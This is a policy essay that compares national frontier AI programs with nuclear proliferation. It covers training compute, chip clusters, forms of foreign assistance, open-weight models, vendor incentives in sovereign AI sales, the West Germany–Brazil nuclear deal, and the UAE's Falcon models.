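An AI model that was among the best in the world two or three years ago is now far behind, whereas India's 1974 device would still be a nuclear explosive today. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a training run that equaled the largest in the world would fall below a tenth of the largest in about 17 months. A fixed threshold of training computation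 would not identify frontier models for long. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

A country can therefore reach the frontier and later fall behind. Staying there means paying for new and larger training runs every year, whereas the hardest and most expensive part of a nuclear program comes before the first bomb. Foreign help that pays for one good model does not keep a country at the frontier. It is also easier for a government to give up frontier AI than nuclear weapons, because it only has to stop funding new runs.

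Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. After two years, the same result would take an eighth of the computation, before counting any improvement in chips. A determined country can therefore build a model that performs as well as the best models of the previous year.

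Whether a frontier model stays useful as long as a bomb does depends on what the government wants from it. If the government wants one particular ability, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, an older model may stay useful for years. But if it wants an advantage over rivals who also have AI, the model loses value whenever they improve theirs. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a much larger one, but a weak model probably does not offer the same protection against a strong one.

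A government can also want independence without wanting to build frontier models. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. A government that fears a repeat needs a model it can run on its own machines, but that model can be a year behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much cyber defense work, including sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. They describe Britain as buying domestic computing, national models and the ability to evaluate others' models, with no official claim to match the leaders.

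### What a program needs

A frontier program needs at least six things:

- Chips: a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski take partly from a consultancy. They treat this as the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026.
- Power: the same cluster draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, and new grid connections and cooling systems can take years.
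- Money: beyond the chips, a program has to pay for failed experiments, staff and the next model.
- Research staff: people who can design a model and its training procedure account for a quarter to a half of development costs in some estimates.
- Data: the text behind Apertus fills about 63 terabytes, little enough for a handful of large disk drives. Finding, filtering and checking it takes much more effort than storing it.
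- Training know-how: the developers have to know which designs and settings work at large scale, and much of this knowledge is unpublished.

Know-how is hard to buy separately from chips because laboratories acquire it by running experiments on them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. A country with just enough chips for the final run would have to guess at design choices that the leading laboratories had tested.

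Plenty of chips may not make up for having fewer algorithmic improvements, and Grok 4 is a possible example. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

The way the world's AI chips are used also shows that having them is not enough to produce a frontier AI program. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The frontier laboratories of Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 percent. More than half was therefore probably used for other purposes, including recommendation systems and serving cloud customers, and most of its owners were not trying to train frontier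 models.

### How many chips a frontier run takes

The number of chips still sets a limit on what a country can attempt. Take 100,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they manage 40 percent of this speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

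100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

With 10,000 chips, the total is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The results compare with other runs as follows:

| Training run | Operations | Share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion weights (2025) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3% |
| 10,000 chips for 90 days | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 30% |
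| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from Epoch AI, which labels it speculative. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and Epoch based its estimates for some other models on remarks about what those models cost.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months, which makes it big enough for a serious attempt at the frontier as it stood in 2025. A cluster of 10,000 would take four years, so it fails the one-tenth test unless its owner is willing to wait. With newer chips, fewer are needed. Nvidia's GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the precision common in training, so 18,000 of them could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. According to CSET, Nvidia planned to send that many to HUMAIN, a Saudi state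 company, in its first shipment.

The Swiss results show that 40 percent is optimistic for a newcomer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each chip processed about 723 tokens a second during the Apertus run. At 6 × 70 billion operations per token, this is 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 30 percent of an H100's top speed. The Swiss supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 chips of this class. Running all of them for 90 days at the same efficiency would have produced about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a twentieth of Grok 4's total.

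The estimates for 2025 may also understate what a program would need now. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough to occupy 100,000 H100s for two years. No such run was publicly known by then. The leading companies had put more effort into better algorithms, and it is unclear how much of the apparent pause is due to secrecy.

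Spending and total computing power are better measures of the competition. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for research and development. That half is nearly nine times the size of the 100,000-chip cluster. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

A single run is much cheaper than keeping up with such a company. If the $3 billion to $5 billion cluster lasts four years, three months of its use cost around $200 million to $300 million, plus electricity and staff. A government that has already bought the cluster for hospitals and ministries would give up three months of those services instead of finding billions of dollars. This is the best reason to think exported chips could encourage a frontier program, since they may turn an impossible request into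 a large but ordinary one. The government could do this only if the cluster is big enough, the chips have fast connections to each other, and it is free to choose how to use them.

### What each form of help leaves behind

Who decides what the chips do depends heavily on the form of the assistance:

| Form of assistance | What it supplies | Who has control | What remains if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
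| Cloud access | Computing time, and therefore chips and power | The cloud company | Staff experience, and any data or weights the customer has copied |
| Vendor-operated data center in the country | Local chips and power equipment, some technical jobs | The vendor runs the computing; a local partner often owns the site | The building, grid connection and cooling; the chips only if the partner owns them |
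| Nationally owned cluster | Chips, and usually installation and software support | The national owner, within the terms of its license | Working chips, which age and stop getting software updates |
| Joint model training | Training know-how, often with code and computing time | Whoever holds the weights and the code under the contract | Trained people, and possibly the model and the means to repeat it |
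| Released weights | A finished model | Anyone who has downloaded it | The model, but no way to get a better one |

None of the five supplies everything a frontier AI program needs. The recipient country always has to find most of its own research staff and, except with released weights, most of the data. It usually also pays for what it receives.

Cloud access can in principle support a frontier program. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a national laboratory could rent chips too. But the cloud company can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can end the service. Partly for this reason, IFP, an American think tank, recommends US-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies. It argues that chips sold directly can no longer be monitored or controlled once they cross the border. AI Frontiers adds that cloud companies could detect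 large training runs and stop them. A national program that depended on a foreign cloud company's consent would barely meet the condition of control.

The Gulf deals include both vendor-operated and nationally owned computing, and CSET shows that the two leave the host country with different assets and experience. Under the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside data centers that G42 owns. If Microsoft left, G42 would keep the buildings and the experience of running them. Under Nvidia's deal with HUMAIN, a Saudi company, HUMAIN would own the chips and operate the whole system, and Saudi officials have said it would train national models.

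CSET describes a preliminary agreement to export up to 500,000 advanced chips a year to the Emirates, of which 100,000 would go to systems run by G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating there. The country could direct only G42's share to its own training run. Even so, 100,000 chips are enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model, so a small share of a very large deal may help a national program more than all of a modest one.

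Chips that a country owns keep working if the supplier leaves, but they become less useful over time. The Swiss engineers found several faults in Nvidia's software that later versions fixed. A country without access to updates would have to live with such faults or work around them itself. The Swiss did both, but they had help from Nvidia's engineers.

### Whether running a data center teaches anyone to train a model

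The Swiss experience is the best available evidence on whether operating a supercomputer teaches its staff to train AI models. Staff at the Swiss supercomputing center already knew how to run thousands of chips for climate models and other research, but training Apertus was still so difficult that success was, in their words, "far from guaranteed".

Coles and colleagues describe a long series of problems that appeared only when thousands of chips worked on one model for weeks:

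- Other users' files slowed down the shared storage, so the speed of training varied greatly from one run to the next.
- Control messages got stuck in network congestion, which slowed the exchange of results among chips.
- A flaw in Linux, which Nvidia's driver could trigger, kept crashing machines. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for the Swiss system did not include the fix.
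- In a later stage of training, two programs on the same machine sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of this was 0.6 percent in a small test and about 78 percent on 256 machines.

The port problem shows why experience with small clusters transfers poorly to large ones. A team could run hundreds of small jobs without noticing a fault that would stop most large jobs. The Swiss engineers had to find and fix such faults themselves, and they conclude that the project strengthened the center's expertise. They have since begun turning what they learned into tools for later projects.

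They learned this, though, by supporting the training of a model that others had designed. All 17 members of the core team that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list worked at the two universities. Staff from the supercomputing center appear among the other contributors and the advisers. The universities' researchers chose the data, the design and the training procedure, while the center's engineers made the system fast and reliable enough for the training run. The engineers also did some work on the model itself, rewriting one part so that it ran about 20 percent faster.

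People who run a data center for a foreign tenant would probably learn much less. At the Stargate campus in the Emirates, local partners are to provide land, money and hosting, while OpenAI and other foreign companies operate the models and software. The local staff would learn about power, cooling and replacing hardware, skills that a national program also needs but can hire for more easily. There is little evidence on what such staff do later, and some may move to the foreign companies' engineering teams and learn more there.

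Apertus is only one project, and its engineers are describing their own success. Switzerland also had strong AI researchers before it bought the chips. Still, the case supports a narrow version of the third premise. Imported hardware helped build training expertise because a local research team controlled it and used it to train a model, with the supplier's engineers available to help. If a foreign company had controlled the same hardware, the Swiss would have learned little about training. The staff of South Africa's enrichment plant also learned largely through their own trial and error.

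### Chips and fissile material

Sastry and colleagues compared chips with uranium because governments can control the supply of both. Nvidia has between 70 and 95 percent of the AI chip market, which Dohmen and Bresnick cite as one reason countries depend so heavily on American companies.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison. He has an obvious interest in doing so, but there are good grounds for agreeing with him:

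- Weapons-grade material has few civilian uses, whereas nearly all AI chips do ordinary commercial work.
- A few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium make a bomb, so a small theft is dangerous. A few stolen chips are almost useless to a frontier program, which needs tens of thousands.
- The amount of fissile material in a bomb depends largely on physics. The number of chips behind a given AI ability falls every year as algorithms improve.
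- Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years or more. Chips lose much of their value in a few years.
- Nobody can use plutonium over the internet. Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba already use large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and other countries in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers.

Critics of chip exports can accept all of this and still want controls. The AI Frontiers article traces the problem to the chips being general-purpose, which means the seller cannot decide what buyers do with them. It reports that 100 of 103 Chinese models from 2024 were trained on American hardware. American chips have therefore helped build rivals to American models, although the figure covers developers that had chosen to train models anyway.

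A cluster of AI chips is more like a centrifuge plant than like fissile material. The plant's owner can switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material, much as the cluster's owner can switch from answering questions to training a model. In both cases, outsiders worry about how quickly the owner could switch.

Even this comparison overstates the danger of most AI exports, because an enrichment plant removes the main obstacle to a bomb, while a cluster removes only one of several obstacles to a frontier model. The remaining obstacles, staff and know-how, are a large part of what separates the leading laboratories from everyone else. Kroenig's result for sensitive nuclear assistance would therefore apply only to a large cluster under national control, in a country that already had researchers who knew how to use it.

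AI chips can be used remotely, which also weakens the link between assistance and a national program. A country that hosted a reactor gained equipment and training. But a data center in Malaysia may help a Chinese developer more than it helps Malaysia, and a country without a large data center could train a model on chips rented abroad. The number of chips in a country would therefore be a poor measure of the AI assistance it has received, perhaps worse than Fuhrmann's count of nuclear agreements was as a measure of nuclear assistance.

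### Open-weight models as a substitute or a starting point

Open-weight models give a country much of what it might want from a national program without the cost of training, and nobody can take the weights back once the country has stored them. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, so a government with a few hundred chips could run several copies.

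Kimi K3 is still weaker than the best closed models in at least one field that governments care about. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from those models.

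For a government that mainly wants independence, such a gap may be acceptable. Cultural reasons for a national program are also weakening because, as Dohmen and Bresnick note, the leading developers increasingly train their models on text in languages other than English. Dohmen and Bresnick expect most countries to keep relying on models from a few companies in the United States, China and Europe. Open weights can discourage a national program, and cheap American reactor fuel had a similar effect in Sweden. But Sweden then depended on continued deliveries, while a country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model without the supplier, so the supplier gains no power to punish it for starting its own program.

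Open models may instead be a first step. A team that adapts one learns how to prepare data, run training software and test the results, but on a very small scale. Adapting a model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of local text takes about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly 1/1,500 of the number needed to train Apertus. 64 H100s could finish the job in about two days. Almost none of the faults the Swiss team ran into would appear in such a short job on so few machines.

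Weights alone also reveal little about how developers made the model. Dohmen and Bresnick distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the data, code and methods. Most Chinese models are open-weight, while Apertus is open-source. Its developers released their data scripts, training code and intermediate versions, from which another country can learn much more about training than it could from a more capable model released without such materials.

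Open models and tools help teams that have already decided to train from scratch. The Swiss team built on Nvidia's published training software and a public collection of web text. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to sort the examples for the later stages of training. These open releases reduced the cost of a national model, though one far below the frontier.

On balance, open weights probably make new frontier programs less likely, because most governments can get a good enough model for a small fraction of the price. That could change if developers stopped releasing their best models, a possibility Woodward and Rogoyski raise. Countries that had relied on those releases would already have clusters and experienced staff, and their public services would depend on models that were falling behind. Some might then consider training their own models for the first time.

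## Vendors selling sovereign AI and the interests they create

A downloaded model would meet most governments' needs, yet many also buy AI hardware and services marketed as sovereign AI. Large companies compete to supply them. These sales could lead to national frontier programs even where the equipment is inadequate for one. Large purchases give people in the country budgets, assets or jobs to protect, and those people may later press for more, as India's nuclear scientists did.

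### What the companies sell

Jensen Huang argues that every country should produce its own intelligence. Nvidia gains from any heavy use of its chips, whether or not a country trains its own models. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand* describes Nvidia management's argument that the big cloud companies earn money directly from generating tokens, and that this revenue covers the cost of their chips.

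McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia Has a Brilliant AI Business Poised to More Than Double Revenue*, expected Nvidia's sovereign AI sales to exceed $20 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, more than twice the previous year's figure. According to Futurum Group, they exceeded $30 billion, more than three times the previous year's figure. Both comparisons imply sales of about $10 billion or less in fiscal 2025. At $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, $30 billion would pay for six to ten clusters large enough for a serious attempt at building frontier AI. The total does not show whether any single buyer got that many chips, or whether the buyers were ministries or private companies. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore contributed the most. All five had AI researchers and technology companies long before Nvidia's sovereign AI campaign, so they are poor examples of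 vendors creating an ambition where none existed.

More recent totals give less information about sales to governments. In May 2026, Nvidia began dividing its data center sales between the largest cloud companies and everyone else (Futurum Group, *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, 2026). *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $49 billion of the $89 billion in the following quarter. The remaining $40 billion combines sales to sovereign buyers, ordinary businesses and regional cloud providers.

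OpenAI's offer is narrower and includes nothing that would help a partner country train its own model. The company launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, aiming for ten projects in a first phase (OpenAI, 2025). It would help partners build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and raise funds for start-ups from local capital and its own. Partners would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centers.

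The national versions follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises "sovereign AI capability" through a partnership with G42 and four foreign companies. *Introducing Stargate UK* says that computers in Britain would run OpenAI's models for specialist uses where legal jurisdiction matters. In Australia, OpenAI added training for workers. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said in May 2025 that the company would also work with countries that could not afford multibillion-dollar data centers like the Emirati one (Fortune, 2025). The main product for those countries is presumably ChatGPT.

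American cloud companies address the fear that foreigners could read a government's data. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes "confidential computing", which lets a customer train, adapt and query models without exposing its data, even to the cloud provider. By April 2026, at least two American providers offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, at a higher price than ordinary computing. The provider still owns the machines, so confidential computing doesn't protect the customer from being cut off.

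Huawei's offer is the least clear. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips, because its estimated output of 805,000 chips that year fell far short of Chinese demand. Huawei did not plan to have a chip matching Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. As of December 2025, China mainly offered free models, which buyers could run on American hardware.

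| Seller | What it sells | What the buyer can do with it | If the buyer starts a frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, networking and software | Run, host or train models | Nvidia sells more chips |
| OpenAI | Data center partnerships and a customized ChatGPT | Use and host OpenAI's models | OpenAI gains a rival |
| American cloud companies | Computing time, some of it in local data centers | Use and adapt models, or train them with the provider's consent | They earn more rent, unless the buyer gets its own chips |
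| Huawei | Chips, once it has enough to export | Run, host or train models | Huawei sells more chips |

The last column matters because vendors want to keep their customers dependent, as people often say, but on different things. A country that trained a frontier model every year on Nvidia's chips would be one of the company's best customers, and it would depend on Nvidia just as much as a country that only ran other people's models. OpenAI would lose that country as a customer and have to compete with it. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to encourage national frontier programs, while OpenAI has one to discourage them.

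### Who gains inside the country

Four kinds of organization could gain from a purchase, and they would not all want a national model.

A ministry with an AI budget has to justify it every year. This gives it some reason to want a national model, which is easier to show off than faster paperwork. But a minister can also show off a new data center campus that a foreign company runs.

The state company or telecom that owns the cluster needs to keep it busy, because a $4 billion cluster that lasts four years loses about $2.7 million of its value every day, whether or not anybody uses it. A large training run would fill it for months, but so would any other paying customer, and a foreign developer might pay more promptly than the country's own science ministry.

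An investment fund wants returns, and a latecomer's frontier model is a risky investment. If the fund has put money into Stargate, as OpenAI proposes, it also has a stake in OpenAI's success and might argue against a domestic rival.

The laboratory promised computing time is the one with a direct interest in training models. Its researchers want to build them, larger models help their careers, and they can tell the government that the chips are already there. A contract that reserves cluster time for local researchers is therefore more likely to create advocates for a frontier program than a much larger contract that reserves none.

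Sellers of sovereign AI can choose local partners that gain from hosting it, as happened in Honduras. In November 2025, the Honduran government launched a "sovereign AI platform" and spoke of national ownership and technological independence. MeetKai, a California company, supplied the infrastructure through Hondutel, the state-owned telecom. CNAS recommends that other American exporters copy this arrangement, because Hondutel gave MeetKai regulatory standing and access to the government that it could not have gained alone. Hondutel now has a reason to defend the platform and ask for a bigger one, but the platform is an American company's product.

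Unused chips could also create pressure to use them. AI Frontiers expects countries without a good plan for their chips to rent them out, most likely to Chinese developers, as in Malaysia. The option to rent makes a national training run less tempting, because the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster that can find tenants would give up perhaps $200 million to $300 million in rent for a three-month run. If a license forbids foreign tenants, or rents have collapsed, the run costs little beyond electricity and staff. The government would then find it hard to refuse the laboratory's request, much as India's government found it hard to refuse a test of its nearly finished nuclear device in 1974.

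For now, the claim that AI purchases create advocates for frontier programs rests on reasoning about incentives. A brief web search found no documented case of a cluster owner, ministry or laboratory using a foreign-supplied cluster to lobby for a larger national model, and no reliable figures on how much national clusters sit idle. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence against the claim, since most of these clusters are new and Bhabha did much of his lobbying in private.

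### West Germany's sale to Brazil

Historians have had time to read the files on the nuclear trade. On 27 June 1975, West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing plants, train Brazilian staff, and help build eight power reactors over fifteen years. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the deal's value at around 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export in German history.

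Bandarra argues that West Germany's motives were mostly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's new government needed jobs and expected the deal to create more than 100,000 over its lifetime. Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a reactor company owned by Siemens and AEG, wanted to break into a market that General Electric and Westinghouse dominated. It had few potential customers, because the Soviet bloc was closed and most Western industrial countries had their own reactor makers. Gall (1976) reports in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* that the deal promised contracts for some 300 German firms and secured 13,000 jobs at KWU. The sale thus gave firms and workers in the selling country, too, a strong reason to resist calls for restraint.

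The Germans also wanted to develop the jet nozzle, an experimental way of enriching uranium by forcing it as a gas around a tight curve at high speed, but a 1954 treaty forbade them to enrich uranium at home. Under the deal, Brazil's new state nuclear company, Nuclebras, would pay to turn the method into an industrial process. OpenAI also asks its partners to invest in Stargate, but Brazil, unlike them, was to receive the technology it paid for.

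That transfer of technology won KWU the contract. Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, and one of its spokesmen said the company thought it "pretty well had that business locked up". Then, in mid-1974, the United States stopped signing new contracts for enriched uranium and made some existing ones conditional, including Brazil's. Brazil decided that it needed to enrich uranium itself. KWU, a newcomer short of customers, offered the technology to do so, while Westinghouse, the market leader, did not.

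The Germans also seem to have built a lobby in Brazil, though one of its most prominent apparent members had wanted enrichment before the sale. Siemens began pursuing the Brazilian market in 1968, and within months its local subsidiary had hired a former vice minister of foreign affairs as president. Paulo Nogueira Batista, a diplomat who played a key part in the early negotiations, later became the head of Nuclebras, a job the sale made possible. He was already an advocate in 1971, when he sent his foreign minister a secret report recommending that Brazil acquire enrichment technology from France or develop it with Germany, according to documents published by the Wilson Center.

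Brazil's interest was older still. An admiral, Álvaro Alberto, bought German centrifuges in 1953–54, but the United States had them seized. In 1975, the American embassy judged Brazil's motives to be future energy needs, the hope of a nuclear industry and "the attraction of an explosives option" (US State Department, *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*). Fred Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency, told the West German ambassador that reprocessing made no economic sense for a country like Brazil, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation (US State Department, *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

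The program went badly. Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands, West Germany's partners in the technology, vetoed the export. Many scientists thought the jet nozzle was too expensive and used too much electricity. The first reactor under the agreement did not start operating until 2000. In 1978, Brazil began a "parallel" program, outside international safeguards, to develop its own enrichment and nuclear explosives. The Wilson Center attributes this decision partly to the disappointments of the German deal.

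This fits poorly with the idea that purchases create constituencies that demand more. Bandarra notes that the parallel program had separate institutions and a separate budget from the civilian one. German critics still accused Brazil of misusing German technology, and trained staff may have moved between the programs. But the push for independence came largely from frustration with what the suppliers had withheld. An AI buyer might react the same way if its cluster arrives late or its supplier forbids its intended uses.

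The deal also made enemies. Its negotiators had consulted almost no Brazilian scientists. *Technology, politics, and development* (Cameron 2018) describes how some of these scientists joined opposition politicians in using the deal's failings to attack the military government's claims, though with limited immediate effect. Researchers left out of a foreign-run AI campus would have a similar grievance, and they might advocate more loudly for a national model than anyone who works there.

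### When suppliers compete

KWU's offer fits a more general theory from Gheorghe (2019). *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on competition among suppliers. Each supplier wants market share and knows that the buyer can go elsewhere, so buyers can get lower prices, better equipment and, most dangerously, looser conditions on use. Only the great powers can stop this, by making suppliers follow common rules, and they struggle to cooperate when they are intense rivals.

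India is her main example. In 1955, while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could offer. They also let Britain know that France was bidding. Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor that year, on terms that gave India more control than the French had proposed. India refused international safeguards on its imports and dealt with each supplier separately.

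Gheorghe notes that seven of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, while suppliers competed freely. After India's test that year, the United States and the Soviet Union organized the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Two more countries built weapons between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, so the rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every eight, and then to one in twenty-four years.

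The first of these declines is smaller than it looks because the early total includes the United States and Britain, which are missing from Gheorghe's list of programs that the nuclear market helped. Without them, the early rate is one every six years, close to the later rate of one every eight. Other things also changed around the same time, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect in 1970. In a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Early concludes that Gheorghe's theory could decisively outperform rival theories only if transfers and proliferation rise sharply over the next ten to twenty years.

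Gheorghe argues that competition among sellers helps a buyer get the nuclear technology it already wants, not that sellers make countries want the bomb. She assumes that security is countries' main motive for seeking it and writes that India's imported technology did not compel it to seek weapons. Brazil asked for the whole fuel cycle and found a seller willing to promise it. Her later book, *Market of Doom*, presents Brazil as a latecomer that ran into the suppliers' new discipline, which is consistent with the vetoed centrifuges.

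In AI, looser conditions would mean letting the buyer own the chips, sending engineers to help with training and handing over code. Competition in chips is still too weak to force many such concessions, because Nvidia holds most of the market and Huawei is short of supply. Competition is stronger in models and cloud services. CNAS warns American companies that buyers will turn to "more accommodating alternatives" unless they get open models and more local control. Open models and more local control would do little to help a country train its own models.

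The Brazilian case suggests that challengers are the vendors to watch. A chip company with a small market share, or an AI laboratory losing ground to its rivals, could promise joint training of a national model because the market leader won't. The vendor's government might subsidize the deal, as West Germany's did when five banks lent Brazil $1 billion at favorable rates for the first two reactors.

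### Created demand and met demand

Vendors say that governments came to them. OpenAI introduced its program by saying that many countries had asked for their own Stargates, and repeated this in June 2025. A company would say so in any case, but the claim has some independent support, because governments have not simply adopted the sellers' idea of sovereignty. According to CNAS, for example, Britain's AI minister defines it as the state's ability to have "strategic leverage" to secure access to the technology. A vendor would not have chosen this definition, because it encourages customers to bargain.

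The sellers' interest in repeat business is also a reason to doubt that they promote independence. McKenna calls Nvidia's sovereign business "sticky" and expects it to lead to further sales. The interest in repeat business is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would help create a national frontier program, but not that Nvidia would.

Several kinds of evidence could separate demand that vendors created from demand they merely met:

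- Dates: a government that had published a plan, set aside money or asked for bids before the first sales visit already wanted something. Brazil's president announced a larger nuclear program in 1974, and Bonn then showed interest. If the plan appears after the visit and repeats the vendor's language and specifications, the vendor probably shaped it.
- Failed purchases: chip shortages and license delays sometimes stop a deal for reasons unrelated to the buyer. A government that wanted the cluster anyway will look for another supplier, whereas borrowed enthusiasm should fade. Brazil kept trying after the Americans seized its centrifuges, after Westinghouse kept back its sensitive technology and after the centrifuge veto.
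- Similar countries: if vendors campaigned hard in one country and ignored another with the same wealth, researchers and rivals, a later difference in ambition would point to the campaign. Vendors choose promising customers, so the comparison needs countries that they passed over for some accidental reason.
- The next proposal: minutes, budget requests and tenders can show who first suggested a national frontier model. If the idea came from an organization that owes its cluster to the sale, and political leaders had not asked for it, the purchase helped create the demand.

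A vendor may increase the size of a purchase even when it didn't create the original demand. A government might want AI for its hospitals before any vendor calls, then sign for ten times the computing capacity it had planned because the vendor offered financing and a prestigious campus. Comparing the government's first internal estimate with the signed contract would reveal the extra capacity, which is the part most likely to need a new use.

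## Whether assistance or ambition came first in five countries

South Korea launched a competition to build national AI models in June 2025, four months before Nvidia promised the country 260,000 chips. Comparing dates like these is the simplest way to check whether AI assistance makes countries want their own models, although a purchase may still strengthen an ambition that already existed. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Norway have also bought or agreed to host large amounts of foreign AI equipment.

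Whether assistance or ambition came first depends partly on which kind of assistance one counts, because several early national models relied on rented cloud time or downloaded weights. Sources with dates cover South Korea and the Emirates well, but most of the details below about Saudi Arabia's ALLaM model, India's models and Norway are general background with no named source and should be checked before anyone relies on them.

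### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates came closest to the frontier before the large American deals. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research body, released a small Arabic model called Noor in 2022. In September 2023, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), it introduced Falcon-180B, with 180 billion weights. TII trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023). Its developers believed it was one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large.

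The developers ranked the model themselves, but the amount of computation makes their claim a serious one. At six operations per weight per token, training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it passes the one-tenth test for aiming at the frontier. It also had state backing and did not start from another developer's weights.

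The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained the first strong Emirati model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. The model therefore relied on foreign assistance, and its weak point is that TII did not control the chips. But TII appears to have rented them because it already wanted to train a model, so the ambition came first and the assistance made it achievable.

The larger deals followed Falcon. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat, according to CSET. In September 2024 the American government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft would run in the Emirates. G42 and its American partners announced the Stargate UAE campus in May 2025. The start of this period is slightly unclear because Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) counts $15.2 billion of Microsoft investment and commitments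 from 2023 onward, which overlaps with Falcon.

The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, dates the country's ambition even earlier. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), he cites the appointment of an AI minister in 2017 and the founding of an AI university, MBZUAI. He was promoting the campus at the time, and appointing an AI minister is not the same as planning to train a model, but the minister and the university both came before the deals.

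If the deals had raised Emirati ambitions, we would expect larger training runs afterward. TII's next models were much smaller than Falcon-180B, with 11 billion weights in 2024 and up to 34 billion in 2025. MBZUAI's K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi, also started small. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model with 65 billion weights, trained from scratch with about 35 percent less computation than Llama 2's largest version. That is roughly 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a seventh of what Falcon-180B took.

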